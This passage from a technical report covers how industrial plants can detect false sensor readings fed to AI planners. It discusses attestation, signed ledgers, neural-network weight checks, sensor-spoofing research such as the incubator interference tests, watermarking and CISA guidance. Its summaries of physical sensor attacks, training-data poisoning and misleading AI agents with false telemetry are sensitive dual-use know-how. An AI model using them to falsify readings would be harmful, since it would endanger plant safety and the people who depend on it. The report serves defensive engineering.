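The toy hash from the ledger example, which multiplies by 31, adds the new number and keeps the last three digits, illustrates this. Suppose the register starts at 0, the bootloader's hash is 412 and the metering software's hash is 205. The register goes to 412 and then to 977, because 31 × 412 + 205 = 12,977. If an intruder changes the metering software and its hash becomes 731, the register ends at 503. With a real hash function, the intruder could not find a further extension that would return the register to the value that the unmodified software produces.

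Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM does not collect measurements by itself, so other components have to supply them. Trust in those measurements therefore depends on the program in read-only memory, which no earlier stage has checked. Someone outside the device, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for that program.

The register also records only the last start-up. Suppose the meter last restarted in January, and in March an intruder exploits a flaw to alter the running software in memory. When the gateway requests evidence in June, the register still holds 977.

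### One exchange with a flow meter

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, RFC 9711) defines a common format for the signed report. It became a proposed internet standard in April 2025. A token contains statements about a device, such as its serial number, manufacturer and software version, and designers can add their own. The outflow meter at the waterworks could include its reading in the token.

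An exchange between the gateway and the meter would then have four steps:

1. The gateway picks a random number, here shortened to 5821, and sends it to the meter as a challenge.
2. The meter puts the challenge, its serial number, the register value 977 and the reading of 8 litres a second into a token. Its security chip signs the token.
3. The gateway checks the signature with the meter's public key, the challenge against the number it sent, and the register value against the manufacturer's reference value.
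4. If everything matches, the gateway passes the reading to the planner. Otherwise, it marks the reading as untrusted and alerts an operator.

The meter is the attester, the gateway is the verifier and the planner is the relying party.

| What has happened | Signature | Challenge | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Valid | 5821 | 977 |
| An intruder changed the reading from 8 to 6 in transit | Invalid | 5821 | 977 |
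| An intruder replayed yesterday's token | Valid | 3067, not 5821 | 977 |
| The meter started with altered software | Valid | 5821 | 503, not 977 |
| A technician changed the calibration setting | Valid | 5821 | 977 |

The changed calibration passes every check because the start-up in this example measures programs but not settings. The manufacturer could include the settings, but then every legitimate recalibration would need a new reference value.

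The random challenge protects against replay because the meter cannot have signed it in advance. Lundblade and colleagues require at least 64 bits of randomness, which allows about 18 billion billion numbers. If an intruder had recorded one token a second for a year, the chance that the next challenge matched one in the recorded tokens would be about one in 600 billion.

A valid token does not by itself show that the device is well protected. Lundblade and colleagues set no minimum level of security, and some devices may protect the signing key only with ordinary software. The verifier has to know what kind of hardware a particular model of meter contains.

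In this exchange, an intruder who controls the gateway could also skip the checks and pass on any reading. The planner's operator can reduce this risk by running the verifier on a separate server, which sends its own challenges through the gateway. The gateway returns the meter's signed token along with evidence about itself. Birkholz and colleagues call a device in this position the lead attester. An intruder who takes over the gateway can then withhold the meter's token but cannot alter it unnoticed.

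The signed report has to include the reading, or an intruder could attach a false reading to a genuine report. Anton Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this kind of binding on records of an AI agent's actions. He combined the hash of a recorded outcome with a fresh challenge and had an emulated TPM sign them together with its register values. The verifier accepted the untampered case and rejected a changed model measurement, a replayed report and a forged outcome attached to a valid report.

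This confirms that the protocol distinguishes the four cases, but not that hardware would resist an attack, because the TPM was a program on one workstation. The "changed model" was only a different number in a register. Sokolov acknowledges that users of real hardware would still have to trust its manufacturer and the verifier.

Attestation can also protect equipment from the programs that command it. In one of Birkholz and colleagues' examples, the attester is a device that requests control of dangerous equipment, and the equipment accepts its commands only if the device is in an approved state. At the waterworks, a newer controller could require evidence from the planner before accepting its pump times. This would block an altered planner, but not an unaltered one that had received a false tank level.

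### HistoTrust and the attestation of neural networks

*HistoTrust* (Paulin, Hennebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from the French research institute CEA-Leti that applies secure hardware to devices containing neural networks. The system is designed for companies that have to work together without sharing their data. Each company keeps its own data, while signed fingerprints of it go into a shared Ethereum ledger (a type of blockchain). A TPM stores each device's secret keys, and the device uses them in TrustZone, an isolated area of its main processor.

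A second paper, *HistoTrust* (Paulin, Joud and colleagues, 2023), extended the records to the outputs of embedded neural networks, so that an auditor can trace what a network decided and when. But a signed output proves only which device produced it, and the decision may still be wrong.

The evidence comes from a laboratory demonstration in CEA-Leti's 2021 paper *HistoTrust*, in which circuit boards stand in for industrial robots and their neural networks analyse pre-recorded images. The paper reports that the security measures did not affect performance and that the device met the real-time limits of an industrial application, but a plant with different deadlines would need its own timing tests.

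*Beyond Histotrust* (Pereira, Paulin and Hennebert, 2026) added a defence against changes to the neural network itself. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, and an attacker can alter them by flipping individual bits in memory. Suppose a weight of 3 is stored in eight bits as 00000011. If the attacker flips the leftmost bit, the weight becomes −125 in a common format for signed numbers. The attacker can make such changes with a series of very small messages, which an intrusion detection system may miss.

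According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, the device defends itself by hashing the memory that holds the network's weights every time the network makes a decision, and comparing the result with a protected reference value. If the values differ, the device sends a signed alert to a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), which notifies the other robots. Checking at every decision closes the gap left by a measured start-up, at least for the weights.

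According to OwnYourAI, the device detected the first flipped bit in 3.2 milliseconds, and the other robots received the alert after 2.4 to 7.4 seconds. The affected robot can therefore stop almost at once, but the others may be warned too late if the attack is fast. Suppose an attacker flips bits in every robot at the same rate, and ten flips change a robot's decisions. At one flip a second, the tenth comes nine seconds after the first, so the warning arrives in time. At two flips a second, the tenth comes after 4.5 seconds, which may be before the warning arrives.

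If each robot runs the same check on its own weights, it can detect tampering with them without the alert. The alert is more useful when a robot relies on the decisions of another company's robot. An ordinary signed message would probably arrive much faster, so the blockchain is worth the delay only if the companies do not trust one another to keep the record, as in the tunnel project.

The extension detects altered weights but not altered readings. If the waterworks protected its demand model this way and an intruder falsified the outflow readings, the check would pass and the forecast would still be wrong. Like Dahme's dataset fingerprint, the extension would also miss any poisoning that occurred before someone computed the reference value.

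### What secure industrial protocols already provide

Protocols that authenticate messages are already available to plants. OPC UA, a modern protocol for exchanging data between equipment from different vendors, identifies each program with a certificate. It can sign messages, sign and encrypt them, or send them without security.

DNP3, which many electricity and water utilities use, has an extension called Secure Authentication. When a device receives a critical command, such as an order to open a breaker, it can challenge the sender to prove possession of the right key. The extension is mainly meant to stop forged commands, so a utility worried about false readings has to make sure its configuration covers readings too.

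IEC 62351 is a family of standards that secures several power-grid protocols, often with TLS. Its first version specified public-key signatures for the fastest substation messages, but the signatures were too slow for many devices. The 2020 revision uses authentication codes with a key that a group of devices shares. These codes are much faster, but any device in the group can forge a message from another.

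These protocols alone do not show what software the sender was running, so a plant also needs attestation to detect a compromised gateway.

Few plants have taken even this step, for the practical reasons operators gave CISA. Some plants that bought equipment with OPC UA may have left its security turned off, so counting them all would overstate how many authenticate their data.

### Weak devices, short deadlines and long lives

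Signing time matters much more in some systems than in others. Suppose a meter's security chip needs 100 milliseconds to sign a reading. If the control centre polls the meter every 5 seconds, signing takes 2% of that interval. For the substation messages that must arrive within 3 milliseconds, the same signature would take more than 33 times the limit. Even HistoTrust's 3.2-millisecond check would be too slow to run before each of these messages.

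Slow cables are another constraint. A Modbus reply with one reading is 7 bytes long and takes about 8 milliseconds on a serial line that carries 9,600 bits a second. A common type of signature would add 64 bytes, if the protocol had room for it, and the reply would then take about 81 milliseconds. With 20 instruments on the line, one round of replies would take 1.6 seconds instead of 0.16. That fits within a 5-second interval, but not within a control loop that repeats ten times a second.

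A plant can avoid most of this overhead by not attesting the meter with every reading. The meter could attest itself once an hour and agree on a temporary shared key with the gateway at the same time. For the rest of the hour, it would use that key to add a short authentication code to each reading. A 16-byte code takes 18 milliseconds to send on the same line and needs far less computation than a signature. But because the gateway also holds the key, the code would not prove to an outside auditor that the reading came from the meter.

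The cost of hardware depends on whether the device is new. *Multi-Layer IoT Security Framework for Ambient Intelligence Environments* describes a TPM as too expensive for most small connected devices. *An Adaptive Simultaneous Multi-Protocol Extension of CRAFT* describes hybrid attestation, a cheaper design that needs little more than read-only memory and a unit that keeps programs out of each other's memory. Software-only attestation needs no extra hardware, but it may not be secure enough for some plants.

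Newer microcontrollers include some of the necessary protection. *Memory Offloading for Remote Attestation of Multi-Service IoT Devices* demonstrates attestation on a small sensor board without an extra chip. TrustZone separates the attestation code and its key from the application that reads the sensors. STMicroelectronics' *Initial Attestation using Mbed TLS and the STM32 coupling and chaining bridge* explains how some of the company's microcontrollers can produce a signed Entity Attestation Token. A meter manufacturer could therefore build attestation into its next model using standard parts.

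A PLC from 2015 may have none of these features. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure says that many sites cannot safely add cryptography to existing equipment. He expects them to rely on monitoring and layered controls, and to get secure communication when they next buy equipment.

Attestation also creates decades of maintenance work. Suppose a utility has 12 sites with five attesting devices each, and every certificate lasts two years. The utility has to renew 30 certificates a year, or 600 over 20 years. If 1% of the renewals fail, six will leave a device with an expired certificate. Longer-lasting certificates would mean fewer renewals, but a thief could use a stolen key for longer.

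Advice for buyers of OT products, published by the FBI's cybercrime centre IC3, recommends certificates that "fail loudly" when they expire but do not stop critical processes. At the waterworks, an expired certificate could set off an alarm while the PLC kept using the meter's readings and the planner switched to a more cautious schedule. The planner should not treat the readings as trusted, or an intruder could get around attestation by making a certificate expire.

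Reference values also need renewing, because every software update changes the register value. A verifier without the new reference value will reject a meter that has just received a genuine security fix. If the manufacturer goes out of business, the utility needs another trustworthy source for these values.

Some devices may also still be in service when quantum computers become powerful enough to break the signature algorithms in common use. The smallest signatures in ML-DSA, a replacement that NIST standardised in 2024, are 2,420 bytes long. Sending one over the serial line would take almost 3 seconds.

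### Signing at the gateway

Most plants will therefore start with the compromise described earlier, in which a newer gateway signs for the old devices behind it. How well this protects the waterworks' outflow reading depends on whether the gateway and the meter also attest themselves:

| Where someone falsifies the outflow | Gateway only signs | Gateway signs and attests | Meter and gateway both sign and attest |
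|---|---|---|---|
| After the gateway | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| In the gateway's software | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| On the wire from the meter | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| In the meter's software | Missed | Missed | Detected |

The entries for altered software assume that it was already in place when the device last started. The last column also assumes that the planner receives the meter's signed readings, not averages the gateway has calculated from them.

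The waterworks can benefit from attestation at the instruments without replacing all its equipment. As the water-balance example showed, protecting any two of the inflow, outflow and level readings forces an attacker to keep the third consistent with them, apart from errors small enough to pass as noise. The utility could therefore buy two attesting flow meters and keep the old transducer and PLC. An intruder who then raised the reported tank level from 250 to 350 centimetres within a few minutes would contradict two flow readings they could not alter.

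## Authentic readings that are false, and the checks they call for

Two attesting flow meters would make it much harder for an intruder to falsify the waterworks' readings over the network, but they would not stop someone from making a meter's sensor register the wrong flow. The meter would then sign a false value with a genuine key while running approved software, and every cryptographic check would succeed.

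### Five premises

The claim that a ledger reveals tampered inputs rests on five premises:

1. The sensor measured correctly.
2. The ledger recorded the value before anyone could alter it.
3. No readings are missing.
4. Only the rightful devices could use the signing keys.
5. The planner checked the record before acting on it.

All five must hold for every reading that affects a decision. Strong evidence for four cannot make up for weak evidence for the fifth, because an attacker will look for the weak one. Singh and colleagues apply the same logic to tests of AI systems and limit any claim about a deployed system to what the weakest necessary evidence supports.

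Ledger designers do not claim to establish all five. El Khatabi writes in the June draft that a successful check does not prove that the data is complete, that the measurements are physically true, or that they are safe to use for autonomous control.

An attacker can alter a value before any ledger records it. In the FrostyGoop attack on the Ukrainian heating facility, the controllers sent readings that showed cold water as hot. A ledger at the gateway would have recorded these readings as they arrived, and an auditor would have found nothing wrong with the record.

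Missing readings are hard to notice in the many plants that report a value only when it changes. With the 4-centimetre margin described earlier, the waterworks' tank can fill for 24 minutes without a message. An intruder in the gateway could discard a low-level alarm before it entered the ledger, and the gap would look normal. El Khatabi states that the ledger cannot rule out such omissions by a dishonest gateway. A PLC that could sign its messages would reveal the omissions by numbering each message and sending "no change" every minute.

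Message authentication can fail even if no one steals a key. In the June design, each encrypted message needs a number that the device never uses twice with the same key. A meter that loses its counter in a reset might repeat a number, which can let an attacker forge messages without learning the key. If a technician restores a gateway from an old backup, it no longer has a full record of the messages it has accepted, and an intruder could replay some of them. El Khatabi therefore requires the gateway to record the break in continuity, then resynchronise with the affected devices or change their keys before it accepts more messages from them.

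A planner can also seem to check a record without doing so. The ledger's files come with a manifest that lists the checks supposedly run on them. El Khatabi warns that programs should run the checks themselves rather than rely on this list. Otherwise an intruder could change the recorded tank level and add a note that all checks had passed.

Earlier signatures, better key management and stricter programs can repair all these failures, but they cannot repair a false measurement.

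### Deceiving the sensor itself

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a number, but its parts also respond to signals its designers never intended. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on such weaknesses, divides them into two kinds. In the first, a sensor responds to the right kind of signal at the wrong strength or frequency, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound. In the second, it responds to a different kind of signal, as when a laser makes a microphone register sound. Manufacturers mostly test sensors for accuracy under intended conditions, so these responses rarely appear in datasheets.

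In 2017 Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, tested 20 models of accelerometer from five manufacturers. Accelerometers measure motion and vibration, and a plant might use one to monitor a pump's bearings. The models in the test contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound of the right pitch makes the mass vibrate even when the sensor is still. The sensor then measures

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ)

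where s is the true acceleration and the cosine is the sound's contribution, with strength A, frequency F and phase φ.

A well-designed sensor filters out this extra vibration before it produces a reading. In 15 of the 20 models, the filter let enough through for the researchers to falsify the output. In 13, the amplifier distorted the vibration into a steady false reading. Trippel and colleagues used a phone's own speaker to take control of a toy car steered by tilting the phone. They also made a fitness tracker count 2,100 steps that nobody had taken.

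Software can correct for a leaky filter by averaging two samples taken half a vibration apart, because their errors are equal and opposite. If the true value is 1.0 and the sound adds or subtracts 0.4, the samples are 1.4 and 0.6, which average to 1.0. But software cannot undo the amplifier's distortion. Suppose the sound swings the signal between −3 and +3 around a true value of 0, and the amplifier cannot go above +1. The samples are then +1 and −3, which average to −1 instead of 0 every time. Preventing this takes a better amplifier, a filter in front of it, or soundproofing. Many industrial vibration sensors work on a different principle, so the share of vulnerable models among pump monitors could differ considerably.

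In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) found a comparable weakness in temperature sensors. These sensors produce tiny voltages that an amplifier has to enlarge. Radio interference that reaches the amplifier can turn into a steady extra voltage, which the rest of the system reads as a higher or lower temperature.

Their most worrying test used an infant incubator. When they made its sensor read too low, the incubator heated its cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When they made the sensor read too high, the cabin cooled from 36 °C to 29 °C. No alarm sounded in either case. One alarm compares the reading with the chosen temperature, and an attacker can avoid it by changing the interference slowly, so that the two stay close. A separate air sensor sets off another alarm above 38.5 °C, which limited how far the cabin could heat up unnoticed, but the incubator had no such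 alarm for cold.

The same researchers tested a traceable thermometer, which laboratories use to document that vaccines and samples have stayed at the right temperature. From half a metre away, they made it read 49 °C or 20 °C when the true temperature was 26 °C.

Later work has widened the range of targets. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes interference that travels through a building's power and ground wiring and alters sensor readings in other rooms. *GhostTac* (2026) reports that all 15 commercial touch sensors tested, some of them from robot hands, could be manipulated without contact.

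Such attacks are often less practical than they sound. Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks by range, cost, equipment size and required knowledge. Many attacks with radio interference worked only from about ten centimetres away and needed bulky, expensive equipment and a preliminary study of the target model. Tu and colleagues could shift a reading by half a degree from only 25 centimetres away for a 3D printer, but from about 16 metres away for a consumer temperature controller, although they extrapolated the longest distances from indoor tests.

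Xiao and colleagues found no attack that used heat to disturb a sensor meant to measure something else, because heat is hard to send over a distance and takes time to act. But anyone who can reach a thermometer can warm it, and it will then measure its own temperature correctly while giving the wrong temperature for the process.

At the waterworks, the level transducer sits under water, so its cable and the PLC's input circuit would probably be easier targets. An attacker would have to shift the signal by 4 mA to add a metre to the reported level, which would be difficult because industrial current signals resist interference better than the small voltages in the incubator. A sudden jump of a metre would also violate the water balance. To stay within the allowance of the cumulative-sum detector described earlier, the attacker could add only 24 centimetres a day and would have to control the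 interference for more than four days to reach a metre.

### Redundant sensors

The usual answer to an unreliable sensor is to add more sensors. Suppose the waterworks has three level gauges, which read 2.48, 2.52 and a false 3.50 metres. Their average is 2.83, so the false gauge raises the planner's estimate by about a third of a metre. Their median, the middle value, is 2.52. One false reading can't push the median outside the range of the two true ones. But if interference raises two of the gauges to 3.50, the median is 3.50 as well.

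Tu and colleagues tested a thermal chamber, a metal cabinet for testing components at controlled temperatures, with two temperature sensors in different places. The interference shifted both readings at the same time and by similar amounts, even though one sensor was behind an extra metal panel. Gauges that share a power supply may have the weakness that *PowerRadio* describes.

A second gauge should therefore work on a different principle and have its own cable and power supply. A float switch works well alongside a pressure transducer. It shows only whether the water is above a certain height, but interference that adds a metre to the transducer's reading cannot lift the float.

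Attackers might also spoof different kinds of sensor together. *Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination* (2026) models an attacker who uses interference to falsify the readings of voltage and current sensors on small power sources. The false signals start at zero and then change together as real ones would, so the detector's residual is the same as it would be without an attack. This is harder than falsifying data in software so that it balances, because the attacker has to control two physical disturbances precisely instead of changing two numbers.

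Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither combining sensors, nor feedback control, nor AI-based perception fully protects a system from deceived sensors. Redundancy can still be worthwhile. The incubator's separate air sensor was enough to limit the heating, even though the attackers controlled the main reading.

### Challenges and watermarks

An active sensor, such as radar, sends out energy and measures what comes back, so it can test whether a signal comes from the object it is measuring. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme called PyCRA that uses this property.

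A speed sensor on the pump's shaft generates a magnetic field and measures how passing gear teeth disturb it. With PyCRA, the sensor briefly switches its field off at random times. The gear cannot produce a signal by itself, so anything the sensor still measures must come from an attacker.

An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting, but no equipment stops instantly. In the example from Shoukry and colleagues, the attacker's signal takes 2 milliseconds to disappear. The sensor's own signal takes about 35 milliseconds to fade and could hide the attacker's during that time. The sensor therefore uses a model of its own circuit to predict the fading signal and subtract it, leaving the attacker's signal.

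The same test can help recover the true speed. If the sensor measures signals at 50 and 120 hertz, and only the 50-hertz signal fades as the model predicts, the 120-hertz signal is false.

PyCRA does not work for thermometers or the waterworks' pressure transducer, which emit no signal to switch off. It also assumes that the attacker cannot touch the sensor or react faster than the physics of ordinary equipment allows. Trippel and colleagues, citing other researchers, note that attackers who break these assumptions can defeat it. For example, PyCRA would not detect an attacker whose signal disappeared between two of the sensor's measurements.

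Physical watermarking applies a similar test to the whole process. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed it in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks. The controller adds small random changes to its commands, then checks whether the readings show the effects of those changes.

Suppose the waterworks' pump has a variable-speed drive. Every minute, the controller randomly raises or lowers the flow by 0.1 litres a second from its normal value of 10. Let w be +1 for a minute with a raised flow and −1 for one with a lowered flow, and let y be the reported inflow. The controller calculates

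score = average of w × (y − 10)

Genuine readings follow the changes, so the score is about 0.1. If an intruder replays yesterday's readings, they contain yesterday's random changes, which are unrelated to today's, so the score is about 0. With meter noise of 0.1 litres a second, the score is typically off by about 0.01 after 100 minutes, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

Smaller changes disturb the process less but take longer to detect. Halving the change in flow from 0.1 to 0.05 litres a second means the controller needs about four times as many readings for the same confidence. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem. They prove that a controller can learn the best watermark while the plant is running, even if it starts without the plant's parameters. The proof covers only linear systems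 whose behaviour does not change over time.

*Statistical Watermarking for Networked Control Systems* (2017) extends the method to sensor and communication attacks on networked systems, and *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) extends it to digitally controlled systems that change continuously.

A watermark exposes readings that no longer follow the process, but a sensor that is being interfered with may still follow it. If interference adds 1 litre a second to every inflow reading, the score does not change as long as the controller raises the flow as often as it lowers it. The water balance would reveal this error immediately. An intruder who can read the pump's commands could also calculate the expected response and add it to false readings. The watermark therefore works best against the attack it was designed for, a replay by someone who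 cannot see the commands.

### Limiting the influence of one reading

Because all these checks can fail, a planner should also limit the damage that one false reading can do. Suppose again that the tank stands at 2.5 metres but the gauge reads 3.5. To keep 50 centimetres in reserve, the planner should rest the pump for at most 5 hours. Using the false reading, it calculates a limit of 7.5 hours, but the tank runs dry after 6.25.

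The planner could also keep its own estimate of the level by starting from an earlier trusted reading, adding the inflow and subtracting the outflow. It could then let a gauge reading extend the pump's rest by at most an hour beyond what this estimate allows. With this limit, the pump would rest for 6 hours, and the tank would still hold 10 centimetres of water at the end. Any limit up to 1.25 hours would keep the tank from running dry, because the reserve lasts that long.

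The rule costs money when the gauge is right and the estimate is too low, because the planner starts the pump earlier than necessary. It also fails if the attacker has falsified the flow meters. Few experiments with such planners have been published, so the argument for using them relies mainly on calculations like this one.

### When verification fails

The planner should discard any message with an invalid signature and wait for the next valid one. Anyone who can send messages on the network can send one with a bad signature without having a key, so such a message is not evidence about the real gateway. If the planner stopped the pump each time it received one, an attacker could easily empty the tank by sending them.

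The time since the last valid reading is a better trigger. An attacker can stop valid readings from arriving only by blocking or corrupting the genuine messages, which usually takes more access than adding a false one.

The right response also depends on what failed:

| What the planner finds | Possible causes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| An invalid message among valid ones | Transmission error or forgery | Discard and log it |
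| No valid reading for several minutes | Network fault or blocked messages | Assume the lowest possible level and alert an operator |
| A valid reading that violates the water balance | Faulty or deceived sensor, or a leak | Plan for the lower level and send someone to look |
| Failed attestation | Altered software, or an update with no reference value yet | Treat the device's readings as unverified |
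| A ledger timestamp that has not arrived | Slow or blocked timestamp service | Keep operating, but leave the data out of training |

El Khatabi's June draft supports distinctions like these. It has separate labels for pending, missing and failed proofs, and warns operators not to mistake a late timestamp for a corrupted record. The gateway should also log each rejected message and the reason for rejection, separately from the accepted readings. A burst of failed decryptions would suggest a forger or a wrong key, and repeated counters would suggest a replay.

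The planner must not fall back on unsigned readings, for the same reason that it must not accept readings from a meter with an expired certificate. The waterworks could instead wire two float switches directly to the pump's starter, one to start the pump when the tank is low and the other to stop it when the tank is nearly full, without any network messages.

In this mode the pump ignores electricity prices. If power costs €50 more per megawatt-hour in the expensive hours, and the planner normally keeps the 7-kilowatt pump off for 4.8 of them, the fallback costs at most about €1.70 a day. An attacker who triggered it every day would achieve very little. A 100-megawatt plant with the same pattern of use could lose €24,000 a day, so its operator would have good reason to pay for a second, independent source of readings.

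### What official guidance asks for

CISA and its partners put more weight on these process-level safeguards than on cryptographic ones in their December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology. They do not ask for signed readings or a tamper-evident ledger. They tell operators to know where training data is stored and who can change it, but do not ask for a record of each reading's provenance. The closest they come is a fictional example of predictive maintenance for a generator, in which the operator protects the collected data in transit and in storage and logs any access or changes. For more on protecting data, they refer readers to *AI Data Security*, joint guidance that the NSA published in May 2025.

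The principles are more specific about what to do when an AI system is wrong. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for safe behaviour, and to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's output falls below them. They also recommend training staff to check that output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. For example, staff at the waterworks could open the hatch and look into the tank.

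They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They give this advice because models are unreliable and can invent facts, but it also suits cases where attackers falsify the models' inputs. An agent at the waterworks could choose the cheapest pumping hours while the float switches determined when the tank was too low. Xia's grid experiment supports this division of work, because a compulsory check by ordinary software blocked the remaining unsafe approvals under false telemetry.

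The agencies also warn that when an AI system controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Operators who rely on AI may also forget how to run the plant by hand, so they need to practise manual control if it is the plant's fallback.

Another recommendation is to push data out of the plant's network to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent connection back in. This protects the equipment from an intruder in the AI system, but doesn't show that the data is true. It also suits a forecasting model better than the waterworks' planner, whose pump times must be sent back into the plant.

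### Attacks and defences compared

The table shows which defences can detect each kind of attack. An entry that starts with "if" means the defence works only under that condition. The table omits limits on the influence of one reading, because they reduce the damage without detecting the attack.

| Attack | Signed ledger | Attestation | Residuals and invariants | Second sensor or source | Challenge or watermark |
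|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a stored reading | Yes | No | If other records contradict it | If its own record is intact | No |
| Replaying old readings over the network | If signatures cover a time or counter | If each report includes the reading and a fresh challenge | If live readings contradict them | Yes | If the attacker cannot see the commands |
| Altering the gateway's software | No | If it happened before the last start | If other readings contradict the false ones | If it bypasses the gateway | If the attacker cannot imitate the response |
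| Deceiving a sensor physically | No | No | If other readings contradict it | If the same method does not deceive both | If the sensor is active, or stops responding to the process |
| Falsifying a weather or price feed | If the source signed the true data | No | No | If the sources are independent | No |
| Poisoning training data with slow drift | If the attacker edits recorded data | If altered device software causes the drift | If the drift upsets the balance | If it does not drift too | No |
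| Giving an AI agent a false explanation | No | No | No | If the agent or a compulsory check uses it | No |
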